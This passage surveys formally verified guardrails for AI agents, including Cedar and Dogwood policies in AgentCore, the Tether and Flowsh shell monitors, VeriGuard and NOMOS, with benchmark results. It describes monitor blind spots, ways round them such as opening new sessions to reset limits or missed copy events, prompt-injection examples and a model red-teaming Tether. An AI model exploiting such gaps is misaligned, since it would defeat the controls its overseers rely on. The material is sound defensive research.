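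A careful person can work this out for two policies, but it gets much harder with more. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example, a discount policy in which a new condition in the list of exceptions lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old policy blocked, even though the change looks stricter.

The analysis covers every possible request and every arrangement of files, not only the files the bank has now. Cedar's designers left out general loops and other features that would make the solver's task undecidable. The translation from policies to formulas could still contain mistakes. In 2024, its only proof was a pencil-and-paper one that covered part of the language.

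*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) replaced this with a machine-checked proof in Lean for the full language. The proof guarantees that if an analysis finds no newly allowed request, none exists, and that any example it gives is real. The second guarantee required a way to repair the solver's answers, which can include impossible situations such as a folder that contains itself.

The proofs took 505 hours of work and the models took 158. Torlak had first tried Dafny and ended up with about 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of Cedar. The Lean version was much easier to build on. Five analyses, including the one for "grants nothing new", took one working day to write and prove. When Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications, it found possible mistakes in the policies of three.

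The proof assumes that the solver is correct, so a false "unsatisfiable" result of the kind Philipp's project found in z3 could hide a newly allowed request. The analysis service that AWS runs is also a Rust version, and random tests compare it with the Lean version every day.

### The check between an agent and its tools

AWS applies Cedar to agents through Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a feature of its platform for running agents. AWS announced the feature in December 2025 and released it for general use on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

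The check runs in AgentCore Gateway, a service between the agent and its remote tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway turns the call into a Cedar request and forwards it to the tool only if the policies allow the call. Because the policies are outside the agent's code, instructions hidden in a web page can't disable them, even if the language model follows those instructions.

In the request, the user's identity and details such as a customer's membership tier come from a login token that the language model can't alter. The tool's arguments come from the model and may be made up. A policy can cap a refund at $500, but it can't verify from the arguments that the customer is owed one.

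AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that AgentCore builds the schema from the tools' descriptions, so the validator can reject a policy that names a tool or argument that doesn't exist. When someone attaches a set of policies to a gateway, the solver checks for logical errors, such as a rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, or a ban that cancels out a permission. Administrators can also have a language model draft policies from plain English, and the drafts go through similar checks. When the gateway lists tools for the agent, it leaves out any that the policies would always deny.

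All of this covers only calls that go through the gateway. That suits a customer service agent whose tools are all remote better than a coding agent, whose shell and file tools often run on the developer's computer and bypass the gateway.

Another AWS tool, Rex, applies Cedar policies to each file operation inside a script. In the system described in AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, the agent writes the script in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. The script can reach files only through functions that Rex provides, and each function checks the policy first. In AWS's example, Rex blocks a script from creating a file because the policy allows only opening and reading. A ban on deletions would therefore apply to each deletion inside a script, whereas a gateway would only receive a request to run the script. But the agent has to write its scripts in Rhai,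 so Rex wouldn't control what the bank's existing test suite does if it runs as an ordinary program.

### Rules about earlier actions

Cedar decides each request without any record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) calls it "stateless by design". This makes decisions predictable and helps the solver, but many rules for agents concern sequences of actions. The bank might want the agent to deploy new code only after the tests have passed. Cedar can't enforce this rule by itself, so other software would have to store the test results and add them to each request.

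AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that keeps this record, and AgentCore already supports it, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, but a Dogwood policy can have conditions about past events. If the bank's agent did all its work through the gateway, the rule for deployments could look like this:

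```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"deploy", resource)
when temporal {
  !(AgentCore::Action::"write_file"::request{eventResource: resource})
  since within 1h
  (AgentCore::Action::"run_tests"::response{eventResource: resource,

output.passed: true})
};
```

The agent may deploy only if the tests passed within the last hour and it hasn't asked to write a file since then. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a simpler rule that requires only that the agent called the test tool earlier. Under that rule, an agent could deploy after a failing test run, or after changing code that had passed the tests.

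The difference between `request` and `response` matters because an agent can make several calls at once. InfoQ describes a policy that limits transfers to a total of $5,000. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. If the policy adds up responses, the total is zero and all three go through. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third.

The record covers a single session, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty record. An agent that can open new sessions can get around a limit of three transfers per session. The harness therefore has to prevent the language model from choosing the identifier.

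Dogwood can also compare values between calls. In one of AWS's examples, the agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. But matching values isn't enough to follow a password that the agent has encoded or split up before sending it. That requires a monitor that tracks data from step to step.

The solver can't analyse conditions about past events. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Cedar's theorems are about single requests, so they don't cover the recording of events. A missing or forged event could lead to the wrong decision even if the engine applied every policy correctly.

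A correct engine enforces a policy even when the policy contains a mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a small one, where the stated rule allows refunds of "$500 or less" but the policy requires an amount below 500, so Cedar would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

A more serious mistake appears in a tutorial by three AWS employees, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted as *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The policy is meant to stop a trading agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with a human adviser. As printed, it does the reverse, permitting trades *unless* the adviser was in contact during the last 15 minutes. The tutorial lists the expected decisions 3 and 20 minutes after the last contact, and running the policy on either case would have exposed the mistake.

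## Tether: a proved monitor for an agent's shell commands

Cedar allows or denies a tool call based on the harness's description of it. That is enough for a call such as "refund $40 to this customer". But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and a command's text may reveal little about its effects. When the bank's agent runs the tests, the code in the test files can read, change or delete anything the agent can access.

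*Tether*, a 2026 paper by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind and Google, describes a reference monitor for an agent's shell commands. The monitor runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. Lean proofs cover the policy, but not the software that observes the command.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

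Claude Code's permission rules for shell commands match the command's text. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule about downloads from GitHub may match an `http` address but miss the same address with `https`. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent words the command.

A sandbox's limits are usually fixed in advance, but whether a request to a website is acceptable can depend on the data it carries, which a list of permitted sites can't express (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026, *Flowsh*). Asking the user about each command also has a weakness. *Flowsh* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

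### Proofs that trust the agent's description

The safety proofs of some guardrails assume that an action does what its description says. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent must describe each action in a strict format. A fixed program turns the description into a formula, and the solver z3 checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules.

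In one test, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day. The guardrail keeps a running total, so after a transfer of 300 it blocks a second one of 300, which would bring the total to 600. The theorem states that a system that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. The proof assumes that the real action matches its description "without executing unmodeled side-effects" (Assumption 1, "Structured Intent Fidelity").

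The assumption matters because z3 only checks whether some outcome fits both the description and the rules. Suppose the description is "run the tests" and a rule requires the photographs to exist afterwards. The description doesn't specify what happens to the photographs, so z3 can satisfy the formula with an outcome in which they survive. The guardrail then approves the command, even though the tests may delete them.

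The assumption is reasonable for a payment tool that does one well-defined thing. Wu and colleagues accept that their abstract model may diverge from the real system when an agent has more freedom. According to Sistla and colleagues, other monitors that track data between tool calls, including the one by Palumbo and colleagues, also assume that someone knows in advance what each tool does.

### A trial run on a disposable copy

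Tether gets its description of a command from the operating system instead of the agent. A component called Isolate places an overlay on the file system, so the command sees the usual files but all its changes go to a scratch folder. While the command runs, Isolate records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It then translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions, of which there are 11:

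| What happens | Abstract actions |
|---|---|
| Data reaches the language model | `read`, `recvNet` |
| A file changes | `write`, `create`, `delete` |
| Data moves into a file without passing through the language model | `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` |
| Data leaves the computer | `sendNet`, `uploadNet` |
| The agent gains administrator rights | `escalatePrivilege` |

A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Isolate applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the scratch folder. Network requests can't wait until the end, because the command may need the reply. A proxy therefore holds each request while the monitor checks everything the command has done so far. Nothing can recall a forwarded request, even if the command later breaks a rule and Isolate discards its file changes.

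With Tether, the developer at the bank could write a ban on deletions that also covers the test suite:

```
set Deletable := ["/home/ana/bank/*", "/tmp/*"]

rule keep_other_files : on delete(target)
  if target ∈ Deletable
  then allow else deny "outside the project folder"
```

The second entry is there because tests often create and remove temporary files. If a test deletes a photograph, the photograph disappears only from the overlay, and Tether discards the change. But a program can also destroy a photograph by overwriting it. Sistla and colleagues' own policy for protected system files therefore has six rules, one for each action that can change a file.

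Translating the system calls involves some guesswork, because the record can show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether the second file contains anything from the first. Isolate assumes that it does and reports a `copy`. It reports `concatenate` if the program read several files before writing, and `write` if it read none. If the program prints to the terminal, Isolate reports a `read` of every file the program has read, because the output goes to the language model.

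### Labels for files and for the agent

To follow data from one command to the next, Tether uses information-flow labels, an idea from the 1970s. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, a label has two parts. One is a level of confidentiality, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. The other records whether the data is Trusted or Untrusted. When data from two sources comes together, the result gets the stricter value of each part. This operation is called a join and has the symbol ⊔:

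(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

Kim and colleagues also describe labels that list the people who may read the data instead of giving it a level. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

Tether's security state has three parts:

- T, the agent's taint, is the combined label of everything the language model has seen.
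- P is the agent's privilege, either User or Admin.
- σ gives the label of each resource, such as a file or a network address.

Each abstract action updates the state by a fixed rule. For the contents of files, the rules for reading, writing and copying are:

```
read(r):     T     becomes  T ⊔ σ(r)
write(r):    σ(r)  becomes  σ(r) ⊔ T
copy(s, d):  σ(d)  becomes  σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
```

After a read, the language model may repeat anything in the file, so the agent's taint expands to include the file's label. After a write, the file may contain anything the model has seen, so the file's label expands to include the agent's taint. No action lowers the taint.

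A copy transfers data directly from one file to another without the language model seeing it, so the taint stays the same. The destination loses its old label because the copy overwrites its old contents. The term loc(d) is the label attached to the location of the folder that contains d, so a file copied into a sensitive folder can become sensitive too.

Distinguishing these cases lets the agent do more. If every command that touched a sensitive file raised the taint, an agent that had only backed one up could no longer send anything to a public site.

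### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the rules with three commands. A company's inventory, `servers.csv`, is labeled Sensitive, and a status report, `report.txt`, is labeled Public. A simplified policy allows the agent to upload a file to an outside site only if it is labeled Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Decision |
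|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, site)` | Public | Allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Public | Allow, and the label becomes Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, site)` | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so Cedar by itself would return the same decision for both. Tether can distinguish them because the second command changed the label. The second command itself is harmless, since the inventory hasn't left the computer.

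The label follows the data through any number of copies, so one rule about uploads is enough. Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, keeps a log of events but no labels, so its rules have to reconstruct where a file's contents came from. Sistla and colleagues calculate that if m kinds of action can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes this many patterns:

m + m² + … + mᵏ

Three kinds of action and three copies give 39 patterns, and a chain of four copies would match none of them. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the inventory was read, but it would also block a harmless report.

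### What the Lean proofs cover

Some of the theorems hold for every policy in Tether's language. If one rule denies an action, the action is still denied after adding a rule that allows it. If one policy requires another, no rule can bypass the required policy. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the security state unchanged.

These theorems resemble Cedar's, but they apply more directly to the running monitor because the Tether prototype runs the same Lean definitions that the theorems are about. Sistla and colleagues suggest writing a faster version in a language such as Rust for heavier use, which would bring back the need to test that version against the Lean one.

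Seven further theorems concern the 24-rule policy used in the evaluation. They hold for every sequence of allowed abstract actions, however long. For example, once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it can't gain administrator rights, and secret data never leaves the local network.

Another of the seven states that secret data never reaches the language model. Its first part, which considers only the confidentiality level, is:

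T₀ ⊑ Sensitive ⇒ T′ ⊑ Sensitive

Here T₀ is the taint at the start, T′ is the taint at the end, and ⊑ means "no stricter than". The proof goes step by step through the sequence. Only `read` and `recvNet` change the taint, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. Joining two labels no stricter than Sensitive gives another such label, so the taint stays within that limit after every action.

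The first part of the theorem is only about labels, so it could be true even if Tether lost track of one. The second part therefore follows the data itself through the sequence of actions and shows that nothing labelled Secret at the start reaches the language model.

Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs and Lean check them. Trusting the proofs requires trusting Lean, as with any Lean proof.

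### What rests on tests and assumptions

The theorems take the abstract actions as given, and no proof shows that Isolate identifies them correctly. If Isolate missed the copy in the second command, the report would keep its Public label, and Tether would let the third command put the inventory on an outside site, even though the theorems are true.

The team tested the translation by fuzzing. A program generated workflows with known correct abstract actions, then carried out each step in a randomly chosen way, since Linux offers many ways to move data between files. The team then compared Tether's decisions and final labels with the correct ones.

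In a second test, a language model tried to get around the monitor on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team fixed the gaps it found. Another language model filtered out any action that Tether doesn't claim to cover, so the 0% doesn't apply to those actions.

The trusted base also includes the Linux kernel, the tool that records system calls, the overlay, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The prototype can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated sites used in the tests, so a real deployment would need a proxy that decrypts traffic to real sites. Tether also can't guarantee that a secret has no influence on what the agent sends, because that property depends on comparing two runs, like others Wayne described.

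When the tool is a shell, Tether's assumptions are still easier to defend than Wu and colleagues' Assumption 1, which requires the agent's description of a command to be complete. Tether instead requires its own translation of the operating system's record to be complete, and people can test that translation and fix any gaps they find.

### Results on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software work in simulated production systems. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs, while in the harmful runs it also pursued a hidden second goal. The team used the same rules for every task but set each task's labels and permitted sites from its description.

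The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, the learned classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code. They ran an open-source implementation of Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with the default rules and again with Tether's policy added to the classifier's instructions.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs stopped | MonitoringBenchHonest: false alarms | LinuxArena: harmful runs stopped | LinuxArena: false alarms |
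|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs. On MonitoringBenchHonest, it did far better than the classifier on both measures. The results were closer on LinuxArena, where Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions missed two harmful runs but raised only a third as many false alarms as Tether.

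Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often while the agent was installing a package. Another 7 involved websites that the task hadn't mentioned. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct under the policy, and a person could approve them. The other 17 happened when a search through many folders opened a sensitive file. System calls don't show whether the agent used the file's contents, so Tether treats them as used.

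Harmful runs are rare in practice, so even a false-alarm rate of 5% can make most alarms false. If 10 of every 10,000 runs were harmful, Tether, at its overall rate of 4.7%, would stop those 10 and about 470 harmless ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

Results may also be somewhat worse on new tasks, because the policy may be partly fitted to these benchmarks. The team developed it by having a language model propose rules, running them on benchmark recordings and revising them.

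### The runs that were out of scope

The 344 out of 344 figure covers only runs that Sistla and colleagues classed as in scope. They first excluded runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish, for example because they couldn't simulate an outside service. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, could be recorded by Tether, and fit one of the 11 abstract actions.

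The paper gives only percentages for the replayable runs it left out. In 28.2% of them for MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% for LinuxArena, judging the agent's behaviour required understanding the content of what it wrote. Tether's policy would allow an agent to put harmful code in a file it may edit, such as a faulty transfer function in the bank's project folder, because no data goes anywhere it shouldn't.

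Another 36.3% and 71.5% involved databases or programs that kept running in the background. Tether can detect these without determining what they do, so under a stricter policy it could block them or ask the user. This would interrupt developers more, because they often start a server or query a database. The false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0% don't include this policy.

Sistla and colleagues don't say how many runs they excluded, so readers can't work out what share of all the harmful runs Tether would stop. The comparison with Auto Mode also uses only runs that suit Tether, even though Auto Mode's language model can at least try to judge the content of a file.

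### Temporal rules and their false alarms

A study from October 2026 reports a much higher false-alarm rate for a different kind of formal monitor. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. They wrote five generic rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is:

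□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "at some point so far". The other four rules cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections and changing settings or devices.

Kekatos and colleagues applied these rules to recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and office chat. At least one rule fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

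This is largely because the user in AgentDojo gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. The condition ◆ approved(a) is therefore always false, and the rule flags every destructive action. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to pay people, the rules fired on 79.2% of harmless runs.

The monitoring software was not at fault. On another set of recordings, four monitors each raised 347 alarms, and one of them, VeriMon, has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm.

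More specific rules did better. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the generic payment rule with one that fires only if the payee hasn't appeared in the account's earlier records, false alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The records need protection because an attacker may be able to add false entries. The researchers defeated the tampering they tried by accepting a payee only from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made, and this added no false alarms.

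The 29.3% is not directly comparable with Tether's 2.3% and 5.0% because the benchmarks contain different tasks and kinds of harm. AgentDojo's tools have names such as `send_money`, so a monitor doesn't have to infer what a shell command did. Kekatos and colleagues kept almost every run and used generic rules, whereas Sistla and colleagues kept only the runs that Tether could model and gave it labels and permitted sites for each task. With only 123 harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 29.3% is 22.0% to 37.8%.

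The two studies agree that a monitor needs reliable information about the particular file, payee or task to be precise, and that a more powerful logic helps little without it. Approvals can supply some of this information. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk with simulated customers, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure how well a monitor detects them.

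### What happens after a refusal

A false alarm is less disruptive if a person can overrule it. Kim and colleagues note that Sistla and colleagues do not describe how a user could approve an exception or how labels survive when the monitor restarts. Kim and colleagues' system, Flowsh, also runs commands on an overlay and tracks labels, but it stores each file's label with the file, so the label is still there in the next session. When a command breaks a file rule, the user sees the affected files and accepts or rejects all the changes together.

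On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent in Flowsh completed 67.8% of runs when it could ask for approval and 61.8% when it couldn't. On 17 office tasks, many of which involved untrusted data, the completion rate dropped from 88.2% to 58.8% when the agent couldn't ask for approval. The agent asked for approval 0.4 times per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 9.7 times with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't show to be safe.

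The approver in these tests was a program that always decided correctly. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real users decide better when they see a command's effects.

Flowsh's checks are written in Python and, unlike Tether's, have no proofs. Flowsh also tracks data less finely, giving everything a command produces the combined label of everything the command read. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second in Flowsh and less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox. Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, which caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench because those tasks needed a server or another program to keep running. Background programs are a practical problem for both systems.

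## VeriGuard: safety checks written and proved by a language model

Sistla and colleagues developed Tether's policy with help from a language model. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) leaves all the writing to the model. Given a safety request in plain English, the model writes both the code for a safety check and a formal statement of what the code must do. A prover then verifies that the code meets the statement before the check is used. This applies verified code generation to part of the agent itself.

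### From a sentence to a proved function

VeriGuard's prompts give the example request "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". Suppose the developer at the bank makes this request. The language model also receives a description of the agent, including its task and data formats. It drafts a Python function that will make the decision, which might look like this in simplified form:

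```
def policy(arguments):
    for address in arguments["recipients"]:
        if not address.endswith("bank.example"):
            return False, "Outside address: " + address
    return True, "All recipients are at the bank"
```

The model also drafts the constraints that the function must meet, then looks for anything unclear in the request. Does the rule cover people who only receive a copy? Do addresses at a subsidiary count as company addresses? The developer can answer these questions. If nobody is available, the model chooses the most plausible answers itself. Here the developer decides that copies count and subsidiaries don't, which leads to this constraint:

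allow(R) ⇔ ∀a ∈ R. domain(a) = "bank.example"

R is the list of all recipients, and domain(a) is the part of the address after the last @. The constraint requires the function to allow permitted emails as well as refuse prohibited ones, so a function that refused every email would not satisfy it.

Next, the model writes ordinary tests and corrects the function until it passes them. The draft above would pass a test with one address at the bank and one at a public email provider. It still has a flaw, because `eve@evilbank.example` also ends in "bank.example".

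In the last step, the model translates the constraints into preconditions and postconditions for Nagini, an automatic prover for Python, and Nagini tries to prove that the function meets them for every input. In this example the proof fails because of addresses like Eve's. The error goes back to the model, which changes the comparison to `"@bank.example"`, and the proof succeeds.

### What happens when the agent acts

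Suppose the agent later reads a file with a hidden instruction to email the customer list to `eve@evilbank.example` and follows it. VeriGuard intercepts the email before it is sent. The function receives the list of recipients, finds an outside address and returns `False`.

The weak point is how the function gets that list. A language model reads the agent's input, output and other context, and fills in the function's arguments. Miculicich and colleagues chose this design because an agent's data can be unstructured. But the proof covers only what the function does with the arguments. If the model overlooked Eve's address and returned an empty list, the function would allow the email, since an empty list contains no outside addresses. An attacker may also have written part of the text the model reads.

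VeriGuard can respond to a violation in several ways. Miculicich and colleagues compared them on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten settings, such as finance and commerce, against four types of attack. These results are averages for agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action and let the agent continue | 0% | 38.1% |
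| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation alone isn't safe, because the agent can still take the forbidden action. Adding an explanation to a block raises task completion considerably, since the agent learns what to avoid instead of only seeing that a tool didn't respond.

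### Results, and what the proof added

Miculicich and colleagues used the combined response in their main comparison. The most informative baseline was a language model that received the same information as VeriGuard and judged directly whether each action broke the policy. Both defences reduced successful attacks to 0% with all four models, but VeriGuard's agents completed more tasks:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, model as judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
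|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Simpler defences did much worse. Putting markers around the user's request, for example, left indirect prompt injections about as successful as before.

Two further benchmarks tested access rules. VeriGuard made the right decision every time on the first, which covers hospital records. On the second, which covers what certain users may do on websites, it was right 95.1% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with a published 98.4% for AGrail, a system that remembers earlier safety checks. VeriGuard blocked 99% of the forbidden actions in the website benchmark, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate.

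The researchers also added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. With none of the stages, an average of 53.5% of attacks succeeded. The first draft of the function cut this to about 10%. Clarification cut the success rate of attacks that plant false entries in the agent's memory from 31.75% to 15%. Further checks, run before the proof, brought the success rate to 0% for every type of attack.

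The proof therefore could not improve this measure any further. It can still rule out errors on inputs the benchmark doesn't contain, such as Eve's address, but the experiment doesn't show how often that matters. VeriGuard's results are good evidence that turning safety requests into code and replanning after a block help, but much weaker evidence that proving the code does.

### Agent instructions translated into Cedar

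In VeriGuard, the model writes a general program. A policy language such as Cedar leaves the model less room for error and comes with its own analysis tools. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a June 2026 pipeline that translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar. A conventional program first builds the schema from the tool descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts policies, and two critics send back objections.

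The first critic consists of Cedar's own tools, which check that the policies have valid syntax and fit the schema, and that none is vacuous or conflicts with another. The second critic is a language model that judges whether the policies match the original text. Only the first critic's checks are formal, and they don't compare the policies with that text.

The test case was a medical-records agent for which Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule policy, coding 23 of the rules by hand. To measure coverage, the pipeline's developers replayed recorded runs through the Cedar policies and counted how many the policies blocked. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, none of the runs broke the hand-coded rules, but the Cedar policies blocked 167. The developers attribute the difference to the Cedar policies' wider coverage of the 88-rule policy.

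A high block rate is a poor measure of coverage, though. The agent tried to change a record in only 86 of those 300 runs, and Cedar blocked it in 85 of them. A policy that banned every change would have blocked all 86. The two rules that fired most often both require the user's confirmation before a change. Of the 39 prohibitions in the published policy set, 19 cite the written policy as their source, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied the other 20 from the software Hong and colleagues had built.

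Many clauses could not be translated into Cedar. Cedar can't decide whether an agent has claimed success without checking, or has included more of a patient's details than necessary, because such rules depend on the meaning of text. Other rules rely on separate Python code to supply facts about the conversation. To decide whether the user has confirmed an allergy check, that code looks for words such as "reviewed" or "none", and it has not been formally verified.

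Rules from different sources can also clash. The written policy forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. A rule copied from the software forbids every priority except "stat", the most urgent. Together they forbid an order with any stated priority unless the user has asked for urgency. The two rules apply to different Cedar descriptions of the same tool call, so they don't contradict each other within Cedar.

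### Errors in translated rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often translated rules are faulty. Its system uses no prover. A language model matches each sentence of a policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools the condition should control. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on the tool for changing flights whenever the ticket is basic economy. At run time, a conventional program evaluates the conditions using only the user's messages and the results of tool calls, so an agent can't get past a rule by claiming the user approved something.

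Simple checks on the names of tools and arguments found faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In the clearest example, the shop's instructions said to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get started. This fault can be repaired mechanically by removing from a rule any tool that can satisfy the rule's own condition. In a repeat of the translation with all checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

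Using a larger model didn't remove the need for these checks. One frontier model wrote a rule requiring authentication for all 14 airline tools, but the airline had no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

The checks can't detect a rule that is workable but means the wrong thing. A phone company's policy told the agent to make sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule instead banned payment requests when a bill was overdue, yet it passed every check. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A proof like VeriGuard's would not have revealed the mistake if the constraint had been reversed too.

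Smaller errors are harder to notice. The basic economy rule also blocked customers from changing only their cabin, which the airline allows. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules didn't reveal it.

Even with such flaws, the translated rules cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's changes to airline data, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. Single-attempt task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and changed little in the shop, but neither difference was statistically significant. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 0%, though in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent still sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before.

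VeriGuard reduced task completion more for some kinds of work than others. In AgentDojo's office chat tasks, the completion rate without an attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules allowed the agent to use only links and channels that the user had named, but ordinary chat tasks often involve ones the agent finds by reading messages.

Yu and colleagues have not released their software, and they report that VeriGuard's code is unavailable too, so outsiders can't easily compare the two.

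### The circularity objection

In all these systems, a language model writes the rules meant to restrain a language model. This raises the question of why anyone should trust a model to write a policy if models are too unreliable to follow one.

One reason to let a language model write the safety rule is that it does so before the agent starts work, so a malicious file that the agent reads later can't change the rule. A prover or another conventional program checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model's own assessment of its code. The finished rule is also short enough for a person to read. The whole airline policy became ten rules, each listed with the sentence it came from.

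This addresses the worry about faulty code well, but it doesn't settle whether the rule has the right meaning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation is correct if the original text and the formal policy agree on every decision. As with any specification, no program can fully check this. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that interpreting a plain-language rule is harder than writing the policy code. Some designs leave the code to a conventional program. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), for example, the model only fills in a template, but it can still misread the rule.

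VeriGuard's check is also less independent than it appears, because a language model writes the function, the constraints and the tests. The model sees the previous version of the function when it revises the constraints, and after a failed proof it may change either the function or the constraints. In the email example, it could make the proof succeed by weakening the constraint to accept any address ending in "bank.example". Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person must confirm that the constraints match the request.

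*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole. It first turns the requirements into small formal statements, and a reviewer approves each one. A conventional program then uses these statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model writes the policy only after this step, and it can't change the calculated results. If the policy fails, Cedar's analysis returns a request that the policy wrongly allows or denies.

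On 200 test cases with known correct policies, this method produced a policy exactly equivalent to the correct one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In 19 of the other 22 cases, the policy met its approved target, but the target was wrong. Seventeen of those targets required access that the correct policy denies. Vatsa and colleagues warn that if a reviewer approves a wrong target, the verifier will still check the policy against it.

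Reading the rule is therefore essential, but even a short rule can mislead. *RAISE* (2026) describes a requirement that lets managers issue payments only under certain conditions, with an exception for the corporate network. A separate Cedar rule for the exception looks natural and passes validation. But each permit rule grants access by itself, so managers on that network could issue payments outside business hours, which the requirement forbids.

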